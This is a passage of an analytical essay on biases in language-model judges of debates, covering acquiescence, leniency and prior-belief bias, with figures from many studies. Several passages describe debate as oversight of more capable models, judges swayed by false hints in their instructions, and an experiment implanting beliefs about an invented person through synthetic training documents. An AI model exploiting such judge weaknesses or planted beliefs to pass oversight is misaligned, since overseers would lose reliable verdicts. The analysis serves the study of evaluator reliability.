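|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Average | 90 | 20 | 110 |

After shuffling, pro gets 55% of the verdicts. If each side had the same number of close wins, it would get exactly half.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases may interact, but they report average vote margins by length of debate, not by winner, so it isn't clear whose wins were closer. Con won more of the debates in the archive, which suggests that pro's wins were closer, since the side that wins more often also tends to win by more. If so, the interaction would produce a lean towards con, like the one they report for GPT-4.

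Differences between the speeches also do not easily explain why GPT-3.5's lean depended on the labels, because the speeches were the same under A/B and 1/−1. In the debates where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, which can be counted from the paper's tables, pro won 58% under A/B but 51% under 1/−1. If GPT-3.5 had found the pro speeches better, or if the voters had undervalued them, pro should have had a similar lead under both. The percentages come from about 1,050 and 700 debates respectively, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

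## Agreeing with a statement because it has been stated

Liu and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 might have favoured the pro side because it tended to agree with the debate topic. Survey researchers have studied a similar habit in people for decades and call it acquiescence. A person who acquiesces to "Zoos should be closed" needs no opinion about zoos and would have agreed just as readily with "Zoos should stay open", so researchers can detect the habit by asking people about both statements.

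### Acquiescence in people

In 1999 the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick defined acquiescence as the tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses this definition and cites Krosnick's estimate that the effect is about 10%.

That figure summarises several kinds of experiment. In one kind, researchers ask people whether they agree with a statement and whether they agree with its reversal. Across seven such studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. If people contradicted themselves only through carelessness, the two groups should be about the same size.

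Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement because it has been stated, can distort research on beliefs. Surveys about conspiracy theories often present a false claim and ask whether the respondent agrees, so anyone who agrees with everything counts as a believer. Hill and Roberts repeated recent American surveys and found that acquiescence had inflated the surveys' estimates of such beliefs (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, 2021).

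Psychologists have mostly explained acquiescence by personality, since some people are generally agreeable. Sociologists have pointed to status, because respondents may defer to a researcher who seems more important than they are. A third explanation is lack of effort. People tend to look first for reasons to agree with a statement, and a tired or uninterested respondent may stop before looking for reasons to disagree. Some may agree out of politeness without considering the statement at all.

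In people, the effort-based explanation overlaps with confirmation bias, because looking first for reasons to agree is a one-sided search for evidence. But a language model doesn't get bored during a questionnaire, so the same pattern of answers in a model could have quite different causes.

### Three habits that look alike

A model that seems too agreeable may be answering "yes" too often, endorsing whatever claim it reads, or passing work as correct too easily. The first two are hard to tell apart because "yes" usually means agreement. Asking "Do you disagree?" separates them, as these answers from two imaginary judges with no opinion about zoos show:

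| Question | Judge that always answers "yes" | Judge that endorses any claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that zoos should be closed? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you disagree that zoos should be closed? | Yes | No |
| Do you agree that zoos should stay open? | Yes | Yes |

The first judge contradicts itself on the first two questions. The second judge answers them consistently, since not disagreeing with closing zoos amounts to accepting it. Its habit shows only in its answer to the third question.

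A lenient judge passes work too easily. It might call both Ana's speech for closing zoos and Ben's speech against closing them well argued, without accepting either conclusion.

### Asking models to agree

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of acquiescence in models. They took 176 two-option questions from American opinion surveys and rewrote each one to suggest the first option. For example, one question was whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the rewrite used "Wouldn't you agree" to suggest that it was more united. They compared how often each of nine models chose the first option under the two wordings, using 50 answers per question.

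Six models moved significantly towards agreement. Llama 2 13B moved almost 12 points the other way, and two others showed no clear change. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 5.5 points towards agreement (p = 0.04). This was the June 2023 version, a few months older than the one Liu and colleagues used to judge debates. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried GPT-4, but found it extremely difficult to get valid answers from it.

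The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence of acquiescence, because changes that shouldn't matter had larger effects. Adding random typos moved its answers by about 12 points, and scrambling letters within words moved them by 19 to 29. These changes made the model choose the first option less often, whereas "wouldn't you agree" made it choose that option more often. Still, a model this sensitive to spelling might shift by five points for many reasons.

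Braun raised a further problem, which is that "Wouldn't you agree?" is ambiguous. It hints at the expected answer, and it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement. Braun therefore asked the same question in five ways. For a contract clause, a neutral version might ask whether the clause was "Valid" or "Void", and the others would ask:

- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
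- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

Braun asked five models, including GPT-4o, 7,595 questions in English, German and Polish, and compared how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in the neutral version. In English, "no" was 31% to 203% more common than the second option for plain yes/no questions, and 29% to 187% more common when the question asked whether the model agreed. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, "no" was more common for four of the five models. Braun concluded that the models were biased towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

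But the neutral version is a poor baseline because some models chose its first option far too often. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to classify 1,246 contract clauses as "Cap" or "Uncapped", depending on whether they limited a party's liability. Half of them did, but the model answered "Cap" 1,241 times. When Braun asked whether each clause specified a cap, the model answered "no" 790 times, 581 of them correctly. Most of the extra "no" answers therefore corrected its earlier bias toward "Cap", and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%.

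The comparison for "disagree" has another flaw. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing "valid", the first option. But Braun compared those answers with the count for the second option. Measured against the count for the first option, "no" answers became less common in all five models.

A better measure is available from the same data. A consistent model should answer "yes" to either "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?", but not both, so its average share of "yes" answers should be 50% whatever it thinks of the clauses. The following figures, which are not in the paper, use Braun's English counts:

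| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no lean. The "disagree" column is in some doubt, though, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Braun describes the positives in the detailed results for this question as "no" answers. Three of the English tasks alone contain 1,480 positives for Llama-3.1-8B, but the main table lists only 1,390 "no" answers for all seven tasks. If the main table has the two answers swapped, the averages would range from 23% to 61%, and three of the five models would lean towards "no". Either way, the five models do not share a bias towards "no".

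The experiment also can't show how readily a model endorses claims in general, because Braun never asked whether it agreed with the opposite claim, that the clause was void. Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each wording of a task. Classifying a contract clause is also very different from deciding which of two speakers argued better.

### Asking judges about the opposite

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language model judges opposite versions of the same question. For example, they asked whether a text was toxic, and separately whether it was non-toxic. The judges also assessed whether answers were true, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a response gave usable help with a forbidden goal. They wrote a one-sentence rationale before answering "yes" or "no".

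A judge contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both questions. Let *b* be the share of items on which it answers "yes" to both, and *n* the share on which it answers "no" to both. The measures used by Hwang and colleagues then reduce to:

inconsistency = *b* + *n*

acquiescence = (*b* − *n*)/2

The paper defines acquiescence as the overall share of "yes" answers minus one half. When a judge is consistent, exactly one of its two answers is "yes", so only contradictions can move the score away from zero. A positive score means that a judge answered "yes" more often than "no". The main text calls the scores "mean-centered", which could suggest a comparison with the average judge, but the formula in the appendix subtracts 0.5.

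| Judge | Inconsistency | Acquiescence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | −0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 |

Every judge contradicted itself, at rates from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for the smallest LLaMA model. The smallest LLaMA had almost no overall lean toward "yes" or "no" because its contradictions were split almost evenly between the two. When GPT-5 contradicted itself, it usually answered "no" twice. Its scores, weighted by the size of the four tasks, imply that this happened on about 3.7% of items, and that it answered "yes" twice on about 1%.

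All four LLaMA models leaned towards "yes", all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no", and the Qwen models were mixed. Every judge except Qwen 2.5 3B scored within 3.6 points of zero, whereas the survey figures of 22% and 10% give people an acquiescence score of +6 points under the same formula. The task had a similar effect to the choice of model. Grammar and toxicity moved answers about three points towards "yes", and the other two tasks moved them about three points towards "no".

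Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the same prompt three times, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. But a judge can also contradict itself because it misreads the negation. And because "non-toxic" is also a claim, a judge that favours the word "yes" and a judge that endorses any claim would both answer "yes" twice. This experiment can't distinguish those habits the way asking "Do you disagree?" can.

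Reversed questions can make a consistent judge look inconsistent, as they did in JudgeSense, a test of whether judges change their verdicts when researchers reword the instructions. One of its original instructions asked whether a response contained factual errors, while others asked whether it was accurate. Its developers compared the answers directly, so a judge that correctly answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second was counted as disagreeing with itself. The apparent rate of disagreement was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested that the fault was in the test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) withdrew the result and now treats understanding a reversed question as a separate test of comprehension.

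The current version has 880 items and 25 judges, none from OpenAI. It rewords the instruction but never reverses the question, for example by asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". On questions of fact, judges still agreed with themselves an average of 5.7 percentage points less often when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated exactly. A judge that contradicts itself on 6% of reversed questions may therefore be reacting to the change of words as much as to the negation. The direction of the contradictions is more informative about acquiescence than their number.

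### Newer models lean both ways

Newer models also differ in the direction of their bias. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions. In one, they told the model that Savir was probably going to be at a party, then asked whether Savir might be there. Other questions had "no" as the correct answer or asked whether a conclusion was false. They turned off written reasoning where they could, and measured bias as accuracy when "yes" was correct minus accuracy when "no" was correct.

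The results ranged from −0.66 to +0.84. Two Anthropic models fell on opposite sides of zero, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34, which fits the lean towards "no" that Hwang and colleagues found in other OpenAI models, although the tasks were very different.

These scores depend a good deal on how the researchers worded the questions. On questions without a negation, Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time when "yes" was correct and 87% when "no" was, so almost all of its bias came from negated questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99% and 65% on the same questions. Sonnet's gap could come from a preference for "yes", but the invalid inferences may have been harder to recognise.

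Hasan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" with "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet's "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% and Opus's from 10.0% to 66.4%. The benchmark treats the two versions as logically equivalent, but English speakers usually answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" if Savir might be there. The models may have followed this ordinary usage, and they could have done the same with "Wouldn't you agree?" in the earlier survey experiment.

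Some models reject both a claim and its negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) scored four small open models as disagreeing with proposals on moral dilemmas about three-quarters of the time, whether the proposal used "should" or "should not".

### Passing wrong answers

The evidence for leniency is stronger, at least in one task. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models check whether the feedback was correct. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the checkers accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias".

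The problem barely showed in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was wrong. Suppose a checker with similar error rates assesses 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them wrong. If it accepts 96% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones, it judges about 907 of the 1,000 correctly but misses about 56 of the 75 errors.

The error rates don't establish a wish to agree, even though the name suggests one. To check the feedback, a model had to understand the assignment, the student's mistake and the proposed correction. A model that didn't spot a problem might reasonably accept the feedback, since most feedback was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of wrong feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of correct feedback, 83.8%.

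Jain and colleagues tried several ways to correct the bias, and judged each by its largest error in estimating what share of a writer's feedback was correct. The worst single checker was off by 17.6 percentage points. Majority voting can do little about a mistake that most of the voters share, and it reduced the error only to 14.8 points, partly because some votes were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of those votes, the error fell to 4.8 points.

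Letting a minority of checkers reject feedback worked better. When any four of the 14 could veto it, the largest error was 2.8 points. But this method caught only 30.9% of the wrong feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

The most accurate method estimated each checker's two error rates and corrected for them. It uses the same formula that relates a debate judge's error rates to its share of pro verdicts, with correct feedback in place of debates that pro won. It estimated 42 unknowns from the 196 observed acceptance rates for the 14 writers and 14 checkers, guided by human labels for five of the writers. This reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a checker's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback.

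None of this implies a bias towards one side of a contest. Suppose Ana's speech deserves six points out of ten and Ben's seven. A lenient judge that adds two points to each gives them eight and nine, and Ben still wins. If the speeches deserve eight and nine, the same leniency takes both to the maximum of ten, and the judge may then choose between them by label or position. That makes the result less accurate, but it doesn't favour pro once the labels and positions are shuffled.

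Leniency favours one side when the judge assesses only that side's work. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, a judge that accepts wrong solutions too easily will reward the proposer. Something similar could happen in an ordinary debate if the judge assesses only whether pro has proved its case. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which side won, so leniency could have helped pro only if the model assessed pro's case alone without being told to.

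### How much of the pro lean could this explain?

A preference for the word "yes" can't directly explain GPT-3.5's lean towards pro, because the judge had to answer with a label such as A or B. A tendency to endorse any stated claim is a more plausible explanation, but the instructions didn't include the motion, and both debaters made claims. A judge that endorsed everything it read would agree with both Ana and Ben. If it sided with whichever claim it read last, that would be last-speaker bias, which the balanced set cancels. To favour pro, the judge would have to give the unstated motion more weight than the claims against it.

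Liu and colleagues asked for the loser of each debate, which was the closest they came to asking "Do you disagree?" A judge that always sided with the motion would name con as the loser every time, and in a sample where con won 60% of the debates, it would be right 40% of the time. GPT-3.5's score of 37.7% is close to that, but its preference for the letter B and the second position could produce the same score if con was labelled B and listed second.

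An acquiescence effect as large as the human one would be enough to explain a six-point lean toward pro. Suppose a judge ignores the arguments and sides with the motion in a share *q* of debates, and is even-handed in the rest. On a balanced set, pro would get one half plus *q*/2 of the verdicts, so a six-point lean requires *q* to be 12%. The gap between the 22% of people who agreed with both a statement and its reversal and the 10% who disagreed with both is also 12 points. GPT-3.5's shift of 5.5 points in the survey experiment is about the size of the lean too, though it came from an older version and a leading question.

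Acquiescence doesn't explain why the lean almost disappeared under 1/−1 labels, or why naming the sides "Pro" and "Con" gave pro no visible advantage.

Acquiescence is an even weaker explanation for a pro lean in language model judges generally. The larger LLaMA judges leaned towards "yes" by only one or two points, and the OpenAI judges leaned slightly the other way. If these tendencies carried over to debates, LLaMA 3.3 70B should favour pro slightly and GPT-5 should favour con slightly. No one appears to have compared judges' acquiescence scores with their stance bias on the same debates. Acquiescence may have caused GPT-3.5's pro lean, but the evidence is weak.

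## Siding with what the model already believes

A judge has prior-belief bias if it rates an argument higher because it already accepts the conclusion. A model's "belief" here means the answer it consistently gives when asked directly. A model that always says zoos should be closed might award a debate to Ana, who argues for closing them, even though Ben argued better.

Unlike acquiescence, this bias can favour either side, depending on the motion. A judge that already favours closing zoos will side with pro on the motion "Zoos should be closed" and con on "Zoos should stay open". Prior beliefs produce an overall pro lean only if the judge agrees with more motions than it disagrees with.

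Suppose a judge accepts a share *p* of the motions. In a share *q* of debates it ignores the arguments and sides with its belief, and in the rest it is even-handed. On a balanced set,

share of pro verdicts = *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2 + *q*(*p* − 1/2)

If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.3, pro wins 56% of the verdicts, which matches the estimate for GPT-3.5 with A/B labels. If researchers then reverse every motion but leave the speeches unchanged, *p* falls to 0.3 and pro's share falls to 44%. A judge that already agrees with exactly half the motions favors neither side overall, however often it ignores the arguments, so its beliefs can influence its verdicts even when pro and con win equally often.

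In one respect, this explanation fits Liu and colleagues' experiment better than acquiescence does, because it doesn't require the judge to have the motion, only to agree with what Ana says about zoos.

### Scoring claims that come with no argument

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They built a data set of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 were subjective, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful. The arguments for opposing positions had matching structures. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 7.

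In the simplest test, the models rated a bare claim and its negation. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, and the judge praised the negated sentence for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although it contained no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

Every model rated the negations of harmful claims above the originals. With the first version of the instructions, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with GPT-4o-mini at 1.57. The largest gaps, for misinformation, were about 3.4 points out of a possible 6. Acquiescence can't explain this, because a judge that endorsed any claim it read would have rated both the claim and its negation highly. If the original claims were debate motions, these judges would favour the con side.

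Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the judge to assess rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. The instruction to judge independently widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions.

Eight models also explained why they had scored a bare claim 5 or higher. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that the claim had no support but gave it a high score anyway. One model gave 6 out of 7 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act, calling it a "generally accepted truth" that "lacks supporting evidence". In another 11%, the model appealed to an unspecified consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies that the text didn't mention. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its score, but in the 88% of cases the model had at least detected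 that evidence was missing.

Some of the gap may come from safety training rather than belief. Gemma-2-9B gave 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 to the same sentence about white people, which it said "perpetuates racism". The second sentence probably resembled text that developers had trained the model to refuse, since it is hard to believe that the model thinks white people shouldn't own property. Zahraei and colleagues found 199 claims of white superiority for models to refuse, and none of Black superiority, in two public data sets used for safety training. Low scores for harmful claims could also come from this training, so the misinformation results are somewhat better evidence about belief.

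### Essays, documents and debates

The researchers next used 100 misinformation claims and 100 harmful stereotypes to test seven models on three more realistic tasks. In one, the models graded well-written essays that differed only in their conclusions. In another, the models checked a claim against an authoritative document that supported it. This tested whether they would ignore the document when it contradicted their training.

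In the third task, the judge scored two debaters, one defending the true side and the other the false side, in speeches with an identical structure. The researchers swapped the debaters' positions to check that position wasn't causing the result. For harmful claims, the true side's average advantage ranged from 0.36 points for OLMo-3-7B to 2.22 for Gemma-2-9B.

| Judge | Points lost by essays with harmful conclusions | True side's advantage in debates on harmful claims | Rate of overriding the document, misinformation |
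|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

Llama overrode the document about as often as Gemma did but hardly penalised the essays. The tasks used different kinds of claim, which may explain part of the difference, but a model's bias on one task is evidently a poor predictor of its bias on another.

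Asking the judges to reason explicitly made the bias worse in 40% of conditions. OLMo had the smallest gap in the debates, but when it had to reason first, its gap grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. The judges' reasoning often cited the accuracy of the claims instead of the rhetoric.

The debate test is the closest of the three to Liu and colleagues' experiment, but its topics were very different. Informed people largely agree about medical misinformation but not about zoos. A judge that marks down a speech promoting bleach as medicine might still be fair to Ana and Ben.

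### How the gap changed during training

Zahraei and colleagues also compared three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

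| Tulu 3 after | Gap for harmful claims | Gap for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.38 | 3.14 |

These figures are for the first version of the instructions, and the other three versions show much the same pattern. The gap was already large after supervised fine-tuning, grew by about a third for misinformation during preference optimisation, and then barely changed.

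The gap's persistence through all three stages doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that the training data, rather than the training method, caused it. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a gap with any cause could persist. Preference optimisation also introduced new data and a new method together, so either could have widened the gap. The comparison begins after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the gap was there before.

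### Teaching a model about someone who doesn't exist

True and false claims differ in more ways than whether a model believes them, so Zahraei and colleagues tried to create new beliefs about an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him, then compared the models' ratings of statements about him with the ratings from before the training.

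After the praise, unsupported positive claims about Anvik gained about 1.2 points on average, while well-argued criticism lost about 1.1. After the criticism, unsupported negative claims gained 1.3 points and positive ones lost up to 1.7.

Some individual ratings moved by as much as six points, but these are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The starting scores were erratic. The model gave 1 to "Soriel Anvik is honest" and 7 to "Soriel Anvik is compassionate", although it had no reason to find either more persuasive. With ratings this unstable, a few will move from one end of the scale to the other regardless of the training.

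The averages still show that what the model learned about Anvik changed its persuasiveness ratings for arguments about him. There are no facts about Anvik, so the change can't come from accurate knowledge of him. It can't come from differences in writing either, because the texts were the same before and after training. And training didn't simply make the judge more generous, since praise and criticism moved the scores in opposite directions.

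Zahraei and colleagues go further and say the experiment shows that the bias isn't a reasonable way to track the truth, but I don't think it shows that. A person who had read a thousand documents praising Anvik, and nothing else about him, would have good reason to believe he was smart. The model's belief is false only because the researchers made up the evidence for it, and relying on such beliefs could still help the model judge real topics correctly.

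Familiarity is another possible explanation. The model was trained on the praise 40 times and the criticism 500 times, so it may have come to prefer sentences that resembled text it had seen often, whether or not it believed them. Training another copy on documents that repeat the same praise but call it false would help separate familiarity from belief.

### When agreement is a fair reason

A sound argument can't have a false conclusion. If Ben's conclusion is false, one of his premises is false or his reasoning fails, even if the judge can't find the mistake. A judge that is confident that the conclusion is false therefore has some reason to distrust the argument. This applies to the debate test too, because speeches with the same structure don't have equally true premises.

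A judge should use its prior belief if it was asked who is right, but not if it was asked who argued better. Suppose it is 80% sure that pro is right, and con then argues better, so that the speeches are twice as likely if con is right as if pro is. The odds that pro is right fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the judge should still answer "pro" if the question is who is right. If the question is who argued better, it should answer "con".

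Zahraei and colleagues explicitly asked their judges about rhetoric, so the judges were wrong to favor what they already believed. This is clearest for the bare claims, which came with no argument that a judge could suspect of having a hidden flaw. Liu and colleagues asked only for the winner, which a judge could take to mean either the more convincing side or the correct one, though the voters they compared the judge with had decided which side was more convincing.

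Even when the question is who is right, a judge can apply a sound belief too broadly, to a specific claim that the belief doesn't settle. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* gives the example of people who correctly believe that masks protect against COVID-19 but may misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

Prior beliefs are a bigger problem when debate is used to supervise more capable models. The debaters are supposed to know more than the judge, so a judge that keeps to its prior belief gains nothing from their knowledge. If its verdicts serve as rewards, they also train the debaters to say what the judge already believes. A judge that any fluent speaker can sway is no better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this tension for legal decisions, where a model should be open to compelling arguments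 without being overly impressionable.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Many motions have no correct belief for a judge to rely on. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) drew on ten data sets to collect about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions and political controversies. They tested five models in several roles and always allowed a neutral answer or a tie.

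When answering a question directly, a model could say yes, no or that it was debatable. As a judge, it compared two answers of up to 100 words arguing for opposite sides, or scored each separately. In the debate role, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy decided the winner. The judge saw each pair of debaters in both orders. These are the results for 100 controversial policy questions, the ones most like debate motions:

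| Model | Neutral when answering | Ties when comparing two answers | Ties when judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality is partly a facade, and that the models favour the stance they prefer when acting as judges. The neutrality depends on how the question is asked. When the instructions stopped offering a neutral option, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on these questions, and from 85% to 31% on another set of controversial questions.

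But someone undecided about zoos can still think Ana argued better than Ben, so picking a winner doesn't show that a judge has taken a side. In one example, GPT-4o called vegetarianism a personal decision when asked directly, then picked the pro-vegetarian answer in all three comparisons. That answer cited the American Dietetic Association and a United Nations figure, while the other cited no sources, and GPT-4o gave this difference as a reason for its choice. The verdict might reflect a hidden preference for vegetarianism or just a preference for sources.

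The claim that debate judges keep their initial stance has a similar weakness. It rests on how little each judge's tie rate changed when different models debated. Across all the data sets, the rate stayed between 33% and 40% for GPT-4o and between 8% and 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a judge could declare the same number of ties each time while changing its mind about who won the other debates. The tie rates show that some judges are more decisive than others, but not whether they stick to a stance or favour "yes" or "no".

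In a smaller test of GPT-4o, the researchers replaced the full answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", so that the answers differed only in stance. GPT-4o declared a tie on 98% of the policy questions, usually because both answers were too short to be helpful. This seems to conflict with the high scores that Zahraei and colleagues' judges gave to bare claims.

The type of question may explain the difference. GPT-4o declared far fewer ties on questions where one answer might seem better supported. It declared ties 32% of the time when asked whether someone had caused an event, and 7% of the time when asked which of two events better explained a short story. Perhaps a judge favours a bare answer only when it has a firm opinion, as it would about bleach. If so, prior beliefs should matter less for ordinary debate motions than the results on misinformation suggest.

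### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tests whether debaters argue better for what they believe. The researchers gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions and took each model's most common answer in five attempts as its belief. They also asked the questions in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

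All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing the writer's belief, it rated the arguments against that belief higher. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this applies to AI as it does to people.

The judge's own beliefs could explain the apparent contradiction. Many of the questions, such as whether to look things up online during an exam, had an obvious answer, so the judge probably agreed with the debaters about most of them. Its instructions were also to decide "what is the right stance to take". If it sided with its own belief, debaters would win more often when defending a belief they shared with it, even with worse arguments.

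The researchers take the judge's consistency as a sign that its prior beliefs played a substantial part in its verdicts. In the simultaneous debates, it reached 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and presentation orders, and its agreement on a stance averaged 84.5%. If that figure is the share of verdicts for the more common stance, a judge deciding by coin toss would average about 58%. However, the researchers never measured the judge's beliefs, and a judge could be just as consistent if one side were easier to defend.

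GPT-5-chat's ratings are harder to reconcile with the results on persuasiveness. It probably shared the debaters' beliefs, in which case the pattern in Zahraei and colleagues' tests predicts that it would rate arguments for those beliefs higher, but it rated them lower. One possible reason is that GPT-5-chat is a much stronger model than most of those they tested. Another is that it compared arguments on specific qualities such as clarity, which its own beliefs may influence less than a single score for persuasiveness. Asking GPT-5-chat the 145 questions directly would show whether it shares the debaters' beliefs, and so whether the results conflict at all.

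### Grading against the wrong answer

A judge's beliefs can distort its verdicts even when the instructions make them irrelevant. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge following its instructions should accept a candidate that matches this wrong reference.

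Many judges didn't follow the reference answer when it was wrong. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% when researchers replaced the reference answer with a random one of the same type, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' main error was rejecting candidate answers that matched the wrong reference.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the altered references simply confused the judges. For questions that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced the correct reference with the judge's answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched what they believed. They also followed wrong references better on fast-changing facts, about which their beliefs were presumably weaker.

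Belief is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.2 points on the science questions when the wrong reference was plausible and 59.8 when it was random, even though both kinds of reference contradicted what the judge believed. A random substitution can make someone who never played football the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and a judge might reasonably treat that as a mistake in the answer key.

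GPT-5 had almost none of the problem, losing less than three points on every data set. This weakens Lee and colleagues' claim that greater capability doesn't remove the problem, though the claim is true of model size in their tests. Training a model to reason also seems to help. On the science questions with random references, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8.

Telling an ordinary model to reason was less reliable. On the same questions, it increased GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss when the wrong references were plausible. This partly agrees with the debate test, where reasoning first made OLMo far more biased. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss to 34.1 points.

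Arguments can still persuade models, sometimes too easily. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues) found that arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible both people and models thought it was. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models are more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raises it in reply than when they see both positions side by side. Debate judges usually see both sides together, so they may be harder to persuade than a chatbot arguing with its user.

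A judge can also pick up a belief from its instructions. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, but failed it anyway because the instructions included a false note that an expert had found a problem. Liu and colleagues' instructions contained no such hint, so any belief behind GPT-3.5's lean would have come from training or from the speeches.

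### Would a judge's beliefs favour pro?

For prior beliefs to explain the pro-side lean, GPT-3.5 would have to accept more of the debate.org motions than it rejected. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the evidence from other models is mixed. On Triedman and Shmatikov's neutrally worded questions, one model took the pro position 78.8% of the time. If GPT-3.5 accepted the same share of motions, it would have to ignore the arguments and side with its own belief in about 21% of debates to produce a six-point lean. If it accepted only 55%, doing so in every debate would still not produce a lean that large.

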